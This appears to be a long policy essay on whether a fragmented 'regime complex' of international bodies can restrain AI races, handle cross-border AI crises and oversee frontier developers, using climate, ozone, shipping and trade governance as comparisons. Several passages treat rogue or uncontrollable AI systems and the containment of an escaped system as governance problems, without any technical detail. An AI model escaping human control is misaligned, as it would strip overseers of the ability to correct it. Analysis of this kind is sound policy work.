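# Can overlapping international institutions fill the gaps in AI governance?

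## What a regime complex is, and which AI functions lack an institution

International AI governance is the set of rules, agreements and organizations that governments use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. It has no central authority. The United Nations, the European Union, the G7 group of wealthy democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and several standards bodies all work on AI, each with its own members and remit. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) finds that the international response is fragmented and mostly non-binding, while a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.

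Three functions, or results that governance has to produce, are especially hard for such an arrangement. The first is restraining racing, in which states or companies develop AI faster or less carefully than they would choose to if their rivals also held back. The second is crisis response, which means detecting, reporting, containing and investigating a dangerous AI event that crosses borders. The third is developer oversight, in which outsiders examine the companies that build the strongest models and have the power to act on their findings. Each function breaks down into tasks that different bodies could in principle perform. Scholars of older international institutions have already encountered the question of whether overlapping bodies can divide up such tasks or will leave some of them to nobody.

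### From single regimes to regime complexes

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that states accept in one area. Scholars long studied regimes one by one, usually a main treaty and the organization that runs it. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor argued that international institutions had become too dense to study this way. Their case was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. At least five international arrangements affect it: a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, agreements under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centers with large gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Different groups of governments created these arrangements in different places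 and at different times, and never agreed which should prevail when two conflict. Raustiala and Victor called the result a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area."

They expected a regime complex to develop differently from a single regime. Existing rules constrain every new negotiation. Governments choose whichever body has the rules that suit them, which is called forum shopping. Contradictions accumulate where regimes overlap. Since nobody can renegotiate everything at once, diplomats tend to write broad rules and leave the conflicts to be resolved during implementation.

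Chesterman notes that later scholars have disputed whether the absence of hierarchy belongs in the definition. In 2013, Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young proposed a different and in most respects stricter test. They require three or more regimes on a common subject, overlapping memberships, and interactions that the participants recognize as potentially problematic, whether or not anyone manages them well. A long list of organizations that never get in each other's way would therefore not qualify. The term "regime complex" still usually has a looser meaning, which is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject, none of which has authority over the others.

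Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place regime complexes on a continuum of institutional integration. At one end, a single institution regulates the subject through comprehensive, hierarchical rules. At the other, many bodies coexist with no identifiable core and hardly any links. Nested regimes, which have a core and a partial hierarchy, are nearer the integrated end. Regime complexes, whose parts are linked but follow no overall design, are in the middle. Keohane and Victor expect integration where the most powerful states want much the same thing, and a regime complex where their interests diverge. For climate policy, they also think a good complex would work better than any politically feasible comprehensive regime. On this view, fragmentation, the spread of one subject over several institutions, is a matter of degree, and the term is not necessarily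 a criticism.

AI governance seems to belong in the looser half of the continuum. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new China-led body, summarizes a 2025 survey that coded more than a hundred AI institutions. The survey found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe, and only weak differences in function. The weak differences are worrying because a division of labor needs bodies that do different things, and adding more organizations that issue principles does not get the other work done.

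### Proposed institutions and what they leave out

People who propose a new AI organization usually model it on an existing one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists several popular precedents, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) started instead with the work that needs doing, and identified eight activities. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. At the time, they could name existing international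 efforts for only three of the eight (consensus-building, standards and chip export controls).

Ho and colleagues then grouped the activities into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, support their implementation and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer societies access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power. Their list of eight activities, which they say is not exhaustive, conspicuously omits emergency response.

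A wider net catches more. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed forty-nine proposals and sorted them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilization and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits and access

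Maas and Villalobos found that proposals for enforcement were common, and many were for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Very few proposals addressed emergency response. They also found that most proposals were vague about the attributes an institution would need to do its job.

Chesterman has proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with roles in both emergencies and enforcement. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, the agency would draw up safety standards, develop the forensic skill to identify who is responsible for a "rogue" system, share information about such systems and give early notice of emergencies. It would also have graduated powers to enforce a red line against autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and against AI that humans might be unable to control. The agency would cover much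 of developer oversight and some of crisis response. However, it would restrain a race only at the red line, and their description includes no means of containing a system that has already escaped control.

Other proposals are strong where this one is weak. Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, alongside a global moratorium on other systems above a set amount of computing power. If it worked, it would end the AI race, but it has no plan for what to do if the facility fails or someone evades the moratorium. In 2024, a group of scientists from China and the West put emergency preparedness first among their recommendations. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted states to agree on the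 necessary measures and an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. That body would not necessarily have the power to compel a company or restrain a state.

One proposal in the review seems to cover all three functions. Alexey Turchin and colleagues discussed a UN-backed control agency, which they described as functionally equivalent to a world government for containing AI. The proposal is complete only because it assumes away the problem, which is that states have not granted such powers to anybody. Chesterman reports that when the UN discussed AI institutions concretely at its 2024 Summit of the Future, there was no appetite for an ambitious design and no money to fund one.

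Some proposals cover crises, but as Maas and Villalobos describe those published up to 2023, none short of a near-world government gives one body both the duty and the means to restrain an AI race, respond to a cross-border crisis and oversee developers. The proposal by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, one of the broadest they describe, comes close in scope but relies on several bodies. It is itself a small regime complex, made up of a scientific panel, a US–China arrangement and a Geotechnology Stability Board that would coordinate national regulators.

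### The tasks inside each function

Restraining a race takes at least four steps. The states and companies at the frontier have to agree on a limit (for instance, on a dangerous capability or the size of training runs), keep to it, check that the others do, and respond when somebody breaks it. Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of an agreement for fear that others will cheat undetected or that inspectors will steal their secrets. Advanced AI needs a lot of computing power, which helps a little by making big projects easier to track.

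*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It accepts that commercial AI has a regime complex of standards bodies, laws and ethics boards, but argues that strategic and military AI has none, because rival blocs confront each other directly and better institutions would not change that. This is a plausible description of the present, but it goes too far as a general rule about politics, since rival powers did accept the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspections. Still, Ho and colleagues rightly call such negotiations fraught, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where verification failed.

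In an AI crisis, somebody must detect the event, report it to a body that can act, warn other states, contain the system and investigate the cause, in that order. As precedents for the early steps, Maas and Villalobos point to the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency and the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Containment is harder, and they raise the possibility that international coordination would be too slow against a dangerous system already in use.

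An overseer of AI developers needs standards, access to the models, the ability to test them, and the power to act on the results, since without that power it can only advise. Access is hard to arrange because a company that opens its model to outsiders risks letting them copy its weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned.

These tasks also differ in how the contributions of several parties add up. Safety from dangerous AI is largely a public good: it protects those who paid nothing for it, and protecting one country leaves no less protection for the next. That tempts everyone to let others pay. But the temptation varies, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed. Write *x*ᵢ for the contribution of party *i* and *X* for the amount of the good that everybody ends up with. Three rules are possible:

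- sum of efforts: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *X* = the smallest of the *x*ᵢ
- best single effort, or "best shot": *X* = the largest of the *x*ᵢ

If three states contribute 5, 5 and 1, the total is 11 under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a party that contributes less than the others lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, whereas under the best-shot rule each party can hope that another will do the job. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this finding with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

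Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the scheme to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?*. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives the standard examples. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody (best shot). Polio disappears only when every country has eliminated it (weakest link). Slowing climate change takes the combined effort of most large emitters, but a country as small as Monaco makes no difference (sum). Barrett's table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduced, also includes coordination, where countries only need to do the same thing, and mutual restraint, where they need to refrain from something.

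Racing fits the mutual restraint category, which undermines Hirshleifer's optimistic result. His weakest-link parties all want the good and gain nothing by shirking except the saved effort. A state in an AI race may also hope to win. AI Impacts traces the race to the fear that whichever country succeeds first will gain a large strategic advantage. The participant who does least still sets the outcome, but the hope of winning gives that participant a further reason to hold back.

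| Function | Task | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in a race | Agree on a limit | Coordination among the states and companies at the frontier |
| | Keep to it | Weakest link, with a reward for cheating |
| | Check that others keep to it | Best shot for methods, weakest link for access |
| | Respond to a breach | Sum of the pressure that others apply |
| Crisis response | Detect the event | Best shot |
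| | Report it | Best shot, unless only the developer can see the event |
| | Warn other states | Best shot |
| | Contain the system | Weakest link |
| | Investigate the cause | Best shot, given access to the records |
| Developer oversight | Set standards | Best shot for content, sum of efforts for adoption |
| | Gain access to models | Weakest link among developers |
| | Test the models | Best shot |
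| | Act on the findings | Weakest link if companies can move elsewhere |

Several of these assignments are debatable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) places safety standards under the sum of efforts and calls for broad participation, so that developers do not move to countries with lighter rules. But if a single lax country can take in the developers who leave, overall safety depends on the laxest country, which makes this a weakest-link problem. How easily a frontier company could move its data centers and staff is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between large and small companies. The paper also warns that the language of global public goods can dilute responsibility. If everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to neglect it.

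In a regime complex, extra bodies help with best-shot tasks because each is another chance that somebody succeeds. A second warning center, for example, may notice what the first one missed. Extra bodies help much less with weakest-link tasks, because a second treaty does not bind a state that signed neither.

### Four questions and an illustration

Four questions, put to each task in turn, show whether a set of institutions performs a function or merely surrounds it:

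1. Does some body have the duty to perform the task?
2. Does the arrangement bind the actors that matter?
3. Does the body have the means, such as staff, money, expertise, access and legal power?
4. Does the handoff work, so that the next body receives the information or responsibility and can act on it?

A gap is a task that no institution has both the duty and the means to perform. Gaps can exist even in a field with many institutions, because they may all discuss a subject without any of them having to act on it.

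Which actors an institution needs to bind depends on the task. The UN's advisory body on AI estimated in 2024 that only seven states, the members of the G7, belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman cites these figures as evidence that the leading initiatives are hardly global. If the task is to restrain an AI race, the hundred absent states matter less than China, which is not in the G7. But they might matter a good deal if the task is to contain a system that can run on rented computers almost anywhere.

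Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five tasks of crisis response has an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, and that the response works only if all five succeed. The chance that it works is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so even with five fairly competent bodies, the response fails about two times out of three. If one task is a complete gap, with no chance of success, the whole response fails however good the other four bodies are.

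The simplest argument for overlap is that one body can succeed where another fails. If two bodies work independently on each task, each still with a 0.8 probability of success, a task fails only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each task therefore succeeds with a probability of 0.96, and all five succeed with a probability of 0.96⁵, or about 82%.

But suppose that each body relies on the other, so it runs fewer checks, leaves posts unfilled and assumes that its overseas counterpart has already called. If its own probability of success falls to 0.5, a task succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the whole chain of five tasks with 0.75⁵, or about 24%. That is lower than with one body per task. Duplication still improves the odds as long as each body's own probability stays above about 0.55.

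The 82% figure also depends on other optimistic assumptions. It treats every task as a best-shot task. If containment is a weakest-link task, and a second body adds nothing there, the figure drops to about 68%. It also leaves out the four handoffs between the five tasks. If each handoff works nine times in ten, the 82% becomes 53%. The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that the bodies succeed or fail independently. If two agencies hear of incidents only from the company whose model caused them, both will miss any incident the company doesn't report.

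## How climate governance works without a central authority

Keohane and Victor based their account of regime complexes on climate change, and there is now a long record to judge that account by. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Over the following decades they added more treaties, clubs, funds and bilateral deals, but never put one body in charge of the rest.

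### The main bodies and what they do

The convention has nearly universal membership, and its parties meet every year. Its two main offshoots are the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emissions targets for industrialized countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country writes its own pledge. Keohane and Victor judged Kyoto's practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic," because it placed no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it. Governments had tried a version of the Paris approach, called pledge and review, early in the climate talks and then dropped it. Keohane and Victor noted in 2010 that they disagreed with each other about the merits of pledge and review.

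A separate institution, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assesses the science. Two UN bodies set it up in 1988. Volunteer scientists review published research rather than doing new research, and member governments then approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it later. Other institutions can also ask the panel for work, such as methods of counting national emissions. The Bali Roadmap, the 2007 agenda for negotiating what would follow Kyoto's first targets, used the IPCC's findings about safe levels of greenhouse gases to indicate which countries had to act and roughly how much.

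Even when the IPCC delivers its findings, the climate convention's parties may fail to take them up. In Paris, the parties asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC delivered it in 2018, but that December the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the parties formally "welcome" it. The IPCC has neither the duty nor the power to make governments act on its findings.

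Several clubs of states have worked alongside these universal bodies. After criticism for abandoning Kyoto, the United States under George W. Bush started the six-member Asia Pacific Partnership to develop and spread low-carbon technology. The partnership's promised benefits were not very credible because parts of the Bush administration remained hostile to any effort against warming. The administration then convened a larger forum of sixteen major emitters. The G8 and later the G20 also addressed climate change. In 2009 the G20 agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, a suitable task for a club that finance officials attend.

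The World Bank handles much of the money. Together with other institutions, it manages the funds that pay for developing countries' participation in the convention, and it runs further funds outside the convention. One of these, for reducing deforestation, went ahead while the convention's talks on forests were stalled. Keohane and Victor think the Bank's most important step may have been to bring climate concerns into its ordinary lending for farming, power plants and infrastructure. Countries have also made bilateral deals. Britain agreed to test advanced coal technology with China, and the United States opened nuclear trade with India, which Keohane and Victor expected to reduce India's emissions far below forecast.

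### Why governments did not build a single regime

One explanation is that climate change is several problems, and an institution that suits one may be useless for another. Limiting emissions protects the atmosphere, a common resource that benefits everyone whether or not they help to protect it. Research and reliable information are public goods. Some governments want payment before they cooperate. Solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight away from Earth, poses the opposite problem from limiting emissions, because a single state might do it too easily and the others would need a way to stop it.

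Keohane and Victor add a strategic explanation. States with similar interests form a club, keep its benefits for members, and see little reason to make the concessions that a comprehensive treaty would require. But the leading states do not want complete fragmentation, because a state that wants deep cuts has to compensate reluctant competitors. Carbon markets can move far more money than governments will give directly, so that state ties its emissions rules to a system of payments, which keeps the parts of the regime complex loosely connected.

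Timing also matters. Europe and Japan committed to the Kyoto process much more firmly than the United States did. Once the EU had built its domestic laws around binding targets and emissions trading, it had good reason to resist any other design. Others found it easier to add a parallel arrangement than to reopen the existing one.

States sometimes protect a common resource even though each is tempted to leave the job to others. The first to act may profit, as the inventor of a clean technology might, or the action may have local benefits such as cleaner air. Members of a small group can watch one another and retaliate against those who don't contribute. Leaders can sometimes shut non-contributors out of something valuable. This is how MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, succeeded against oil discharges. Major ports could turn away ships that broke the rules, so compliance rose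 sharply.

### The case for a regime complex, and six standards

Keohane and Victor concede that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better, but their claim is about the regimes that governments would actually accept. They support it largely by pointing to the faults of Kyoto. Its Clean Development Mechanism issued credits for emission cuts in developing countries, and industrialized countries could buy these credits and count them toward their own targets. Studies they cite suggest that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits represented no real reduction. The mechanism was very hard to reform because it had a monopoly and was under strong pressure to issue more credits rather than better ones. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the countries with targets so that it could trade carbon, but the other countries did not let it in. For years the UN climate convention lacked a formal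 voting procedure, because adopting one required unanimity and oil exporters refused.

A regime complex should be more flexible across issues, because different groups of states can accept different obligations, and a state that refuses one agreement may still join another. It should also be more adaptable over time, because when nobody knows which policy will work, governments can try several and keep the better ones. For instance, Keohane and Victor wanted governments to write competing rules for carbon credits and to make buyers liable for bad credits, so that better credits would sell for more.

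Without that liability, the buyer and seller of a worthless credit would both gain from lenient rules, so competition among rule-makers could easily drive standards down. Keohane and Victor acknowledge that forum shopping could in principle cause such a race to the bottom, and that conflicts between the parts of a regime complex could cause gridlock. They therefore propose six criteria for judging a regime complex and apply them to the climate complex of 1997–2008.

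| Standard | What it requires | Defect in the climate complex, 1997–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Some economic competitors had no binding rules, so others had less reason to accept any |
| Accountability | Relevant audiences can judge the actors and impose sanctions | Many states had no obligations to answer for |
| Effectiveness | Rules are appropriate, and compliance is reasonable | No credible way to enforce compliance |
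| Determinacy | Rules are clear enough to support long-term investment | No mandatory settlement of disputes |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would overturn the arrangement | The United States was dissatisfied, and other rich countries might follow |
| Epistemic quality | Rules fit the science, managers are accountable, and both rules and terms of accountability can change | Rules had little effect on world emissions and were hard to revise |

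The complex did badly on all six standards. Keohane and Victor blame this mainly on Kyoto, whose institutions dominated the period. But it also counts against the complex, since several of the clubs and funds around Kyoto already existed and did not make up for its defects. Because the standards judge a complex as a whole, a set of bodies might do respectably on most of them even if none of the bodies handles an essential task.

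### The Montreal Protocol and its substitutes

The 1987 Montreal Protocol did more to limit warming than the Kyoto Protocol, although its purpose was to protect the ozone layer. It phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Many of these chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12 warms the planet about as much as 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

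Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, estimated the benefit by comparing emissions under the treaty with a hypothetical world in which production kept growing by 2–3% a year after 1987. In 2010, emissions in that world would have been equivalent to 15–18 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, against 1.4 billion with the treaty. Their calculation for that year, in billions of tonnes, runs as follows:

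- emissions avoided: 13.3 to 16.7
- minus the cooling that further ozone loss would have caused: 2.7 to 3.3
- minus emissions of the new substitutes: 0.9
- net benefit: 9.7 to 12.5

The researchers put Kyoto's reduction target for its first period at about 2 billion tonnes a year. NOAA (2007), the US agency where two of them worked, described Montreal's benefit as about five times that target, and as equal to 7 to 12 years of rising carbon dioxide. The comparison is rough, because the estimate of Montreal's benefit depends on an assumed growth rate and the Kyoto figure is a target, not a result. But a factor of five leaves a good deal of room for error. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, still credited Montreal with avoiding more warming than any other treaty.

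The 0.9 billion tonnes for substitutes came from hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate. The Montreal Protocol did not control HFCs because they do not harm ozone. The Kyoto Protocol listed them as greenhouse gases but bound only some countries. Montreal was therefore creating demand for HFCs, while Kyoto had responsibility for the consequences but no authority over Montreal.

At the time the damage was modest. HFCs cancelled about 5–7% of the emissions avoided in 2010, and the most common one, HFC-134a, was less harmful to the climate than the CFC-12 it replaced. Velders and colleagues also note that industry had phased out about 80% of the old chemicals' uses without turning to other fluorocarbons. The growth rate was more worrying. According to *The Kigali Amendment*, a draft briefing note from the UN Environment Programme, HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016,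 fast enough to double every five to seven years. Most of this growth came from users replacing chemicals that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out.

The remedy was to extend the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. Negotiations took years and involved rival proposals from North America, India, the European Union, and the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. In October 2016, nineteen years after Kyoto, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs on separate timetables for developed and developing countries. Montreal's method of restricting production and consumption rather than emissions suited HFCs because substitutes existed for many uses. By the end of 2025, the amendment bound 171 countries, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate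 interactions* estimates that HFCs would cause 0.28–0.44°C of warming by 2100 without the amendment and about 0.04°C with it.

This is good evidence that a regime complex can adapt, because states moved a task to the body best able to perform it and did not renegotiate the climate convention. The move was slow, though, and it depended on the Montreal Protocol already having almost every state as a member, a method that worked, and an industry with alternatives to sell. If a regime complex has no strong institution, states have nowhere to move a neglected task.

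Even the Montreal Protocol has had trouble with compliance. After 2012, atmospheric CFC-11 declined more slowly than scientists expected, partly because of new emissions from eastern China that probably came from new production. Air measurements revealed the problem, so detection did not depend on producers reporting themselves. Outsiders seldom have a comparable independent way to detect what is happening inside an AI company.

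### Aviation and shipping: two tasks with an assigned owner

Planes and ships burn much of their fuel between countries, and climate negotiators could not agree which countries the resulting emissions belonged to. Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol therefore required industrialized countries to limit these emissions by working through two existing UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). This division of labor seemed sensible because both agencies knew their industries, had very broad membership and already wrote technical rules for aircraft and ships.

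Negotiations over aviation and shipping emissions also inherited two conflicting principles. Under the climate convention, rich countries are supposed to act first, whereas aviation and shipping rules normally treat operators alike regardless of nationality. Developing countries invoked the climate principle, rich countries invoked equal treatment, and they argued for years.

ICAO adopted a global scheme, CORSIA, only in 2016 and under pressure from the EU. In 2012 the EU had brought foreign airlines into its own carbon market. After protests from China, India, the United States and others, it suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents to give ICAO time to act. CORSIA requires airlines to buy offsets for emissions above a baseline, but it does not cap emissions. It covers only international flights, and states can stay out until 2027. In 2022 ICAO's members added a goal of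 net-zero carbon emissions by 2050, but they called it aspirational and did not oblige any individual state to meet it.

The IMO had a stronger instrument for regulating shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. It administers the MARPOL treaty, which its members used in 2011 to set energy efficiency standards for new ships. The IMO set its first target for shipping's total emissions in 2018, and in 2023 it adopted a goal of net zero by or around 2050. In April 2025 it approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that includes a fuel standard and a price on emissions.

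The framework had two tiers of targets for the emissions intensity of ship fuel between 2028 and 2035, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units," priced according to the tier it had missed. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. The framework was already a compromise, since island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions.

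The IMO was due to formally adopt its Net-Zero Framework in October 2025, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia got the decision postponed for a year. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the framework was still largely intact. In early December, however, the IMO put off adoption again, and its members approved the outline of a weaker package as the basis for further talks. According to Carbon Brief, the outline replaces the framework's two tiers with a single curve that splits in two at an unspecified later date, and leaves the targets open. It also lets shipping companies invest in decarbonization projects instead of paying into the fund. Since they could earn a return on those investments, a company might profit from missing its targets.

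The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. The reasoning, as Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* for China's state news agency, was that forcing a divisive decision could complicate the later work on guidelines, implementation and certification. This argument has some merit because the IMO relies on its member states to apply its rules, but most of them supported the core of the framework. Tom Pickerell of the World Resources Institute worried in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that the pursuit of consensus would make the agreement less ambitious.

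Under the new outline, ships would start complying in 2030 at the earliest, more than three decades after Kyoto assigned the task to the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The IMO has the expertise and a treaty that ports can enforce, but its members have not used their legal power to adopt the measure. Assigning a task to an institution closes a gap only if the institution can decide to act, and the states that an intergovernmental agency is supposed to restrain also make its decisions.

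Saudi Arabia's conduct suggests that the subject of an agreement matters more than the form of the institution. It became a party to the Kigali Amendment in 2025, the same year it helped block the shipping framework, plausibly because cleaner ship fuel threatens its oil sales and new refrigerants do not. The losing side has begun to look for other forums. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, has spoken of turning to the International Court of Justice, for example.

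### How much of the failure is due to fragmentation

Critics have a more precise complaint than that there are too many institutions. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, distinguish three kinds of fragmentation by how closely the institutions are tied together, whether their norms conflict, and whether the main states support the same ones:

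- In synergistic fragmentation, almost all the important states support a core institution, and the others are closely tied to it. The ozone regime is their example.
- In cooperative fragmentation, the ties are looser and some important states stay outside the core, but there is no open conflict. They placed climate governance here.
- In conflictive fragmentation, rival groups of states back institutions with contradictory norms, as with plant genetic resources.

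"The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures" finds that fragmentation has both costs and benefits when institutions cooperate, but does more harm than good when they conflict. Small groups may reach agreement quickly, but their deals can be narrow and can make a broader deal harder to reach later. Powerful states can also pick the forum that suits them.

The HFC episode supports part of this, since a closer tie between the two treaties might have produced the Kigali Amendment years earlier. The shipping case supports it much less, because the typology describes relations between institutions, and the decisive conflict over the net-zero framework took place inside the IMO. If the IMO had been a department of a single world climate organization, the same oil producers would have been members of that organization too.

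Total emissions are the critics' strongest evidence. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest emissions gap report, the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as the year before. Some temporary breach of the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit is now unavoidable. Even the path with the lowest possible overshoot requires cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, relative to 2025. Countries' current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 5–8% and 11–15% by those dates. UNEP's own text, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the shortfall in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes for that path and 6 billion for staying below 2°C. These figures assume that countries also keep their conditional pledges, such as those that depend on foreign aid.

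Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that projected warming has fallen since governments signed the Paris Agreement. The world was then heading for about 4°C, according to Dawn's report on UNEP's 2025 assessment. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports a projection of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges. It is uncertain how much of the improvement is due to the institutions. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but it also notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

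The other defense of the climate complex is that no stronger single regime was available, which is probably true. The United States stayed out of Kyoto, developing countries refused targets, and oil exporters would not even agree to voting rules. This defense answers critics who compare the complex with an imaginary world authority, but it does not show that the complex works, because the best attainable arrangement may still fall far short of what the problem requires. In the 2011 version of their article, Keohane and Victor saw "little reason for optimism" that emissions would fall fast enough to stop warming at 2°C.

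The reply also cannot show that a better complex was out of reach. Kigali is evidence that one part of the system could have worked better years earlier. Inferring what was politically feasible from what governments accepted risks circularity. In 1985, a nearly universal treaty to abolish a profitable class of chemicals might have looked infeasible too.

Climate is in one respect an easier test than some of the AI functions, because delay does gradual harm and partial effort still gives partial protection. Five more years of emissions at the current level add around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. But one state that leaves a dangerous AI system running may undo the containment work of all the others.

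### Orchestration as a remedy

Somebody may be able to steer the parts of a regime complex even if nobody can command them. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) call this orchestration in *International Organizations as Orchestrators*. An international organization enlists intermediaries, such as other agencies, city networks or industry associations, which try to change the behavior of states or companies. The intermediaries take part voluntarily. The orchestrator offers them money, information, public endorsement or a place to meet, and can withdraw that support, but cannot give them orders.

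The World Bank did something similar in the late 1990s with its Prototype Carbon Fund, which paid for early projects of the kind that the Clean Development Mechanism would later credit. Keohane and Victor think this experience sped up the writing of the mechanism's rules and probably raised the quality of later projects, though not by enough to prevent the doubtful credits. They want the climate convention to serve as an umbrella for smaller groups. It would set standards for reporting emissions, provide a forum for broad decisions and perhaps instruct technical bodies such as the IPCC. The groups that had made demanding commitments to one another would still enforce them and settle disputes. Since 2014, the convention's secretariat has also kept a public register of climate pledges by companies, cities and investors.

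The evidence on such voluntary efforts is discouraging. In *Transnational climate governance initiatives*, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2017) examined 109 cross-border initiatives, many of them with companies, cities or regions as members. They looked for four features one would expect in a serious attempt to cut emissions: a target, an incentive to meet it, a baseline, and a procedure for monitoring and verification. About half the initiatives had none of the four, and fewer than 15% had three or more. The study assessed design rather than results, and an initiative without a target may still spread useful knowledge. The sample also covers initiatives that no international organization had orchestrated. But without a baseline or monitoring, an orchestrator cannot tell which of its partners deserve more support.

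Orchestration should work best where the intermediaries already want the result but lack money, information or contacts. For example, an international body could probably persuade willing AI testers to adopt a common format for reporting incidents. Orchestration is much less promising when a government expects to lose if the effort succeeds. At the IMO in December 2026, Dominguez could do little besides convene governments and try to persuade them, and those opposed to carbon pricing did not change their position.

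## How trade bodies came to divide their work, and where they did not

Unlike the climate and shipping bodies, the World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorize a member that wins a complaint against another member to impose trade sanctions if the loser does not comply. WTO rules also affect farming, medicine and the environment, where other organizations have duties too. In some of these fields, governments gradually reconciled the two sets of rules. In others, one side gave way or the conflict continued.

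### Seeds, genes and rival forums

For most of history, anyone could take a seed or cutting from one country and breed from it in another. Raustiala and Victor trace how ownership replaced this open access. They distinguish "raw" genetic resources, such as a wild plant, from "worked" ones, such as a variety a company has bred. The 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights gave breeders ownership of worked resources, but raw ones stayed free. Developing countries, which had much of the raw material, were therefore giving it away and paying for what companies made from it.

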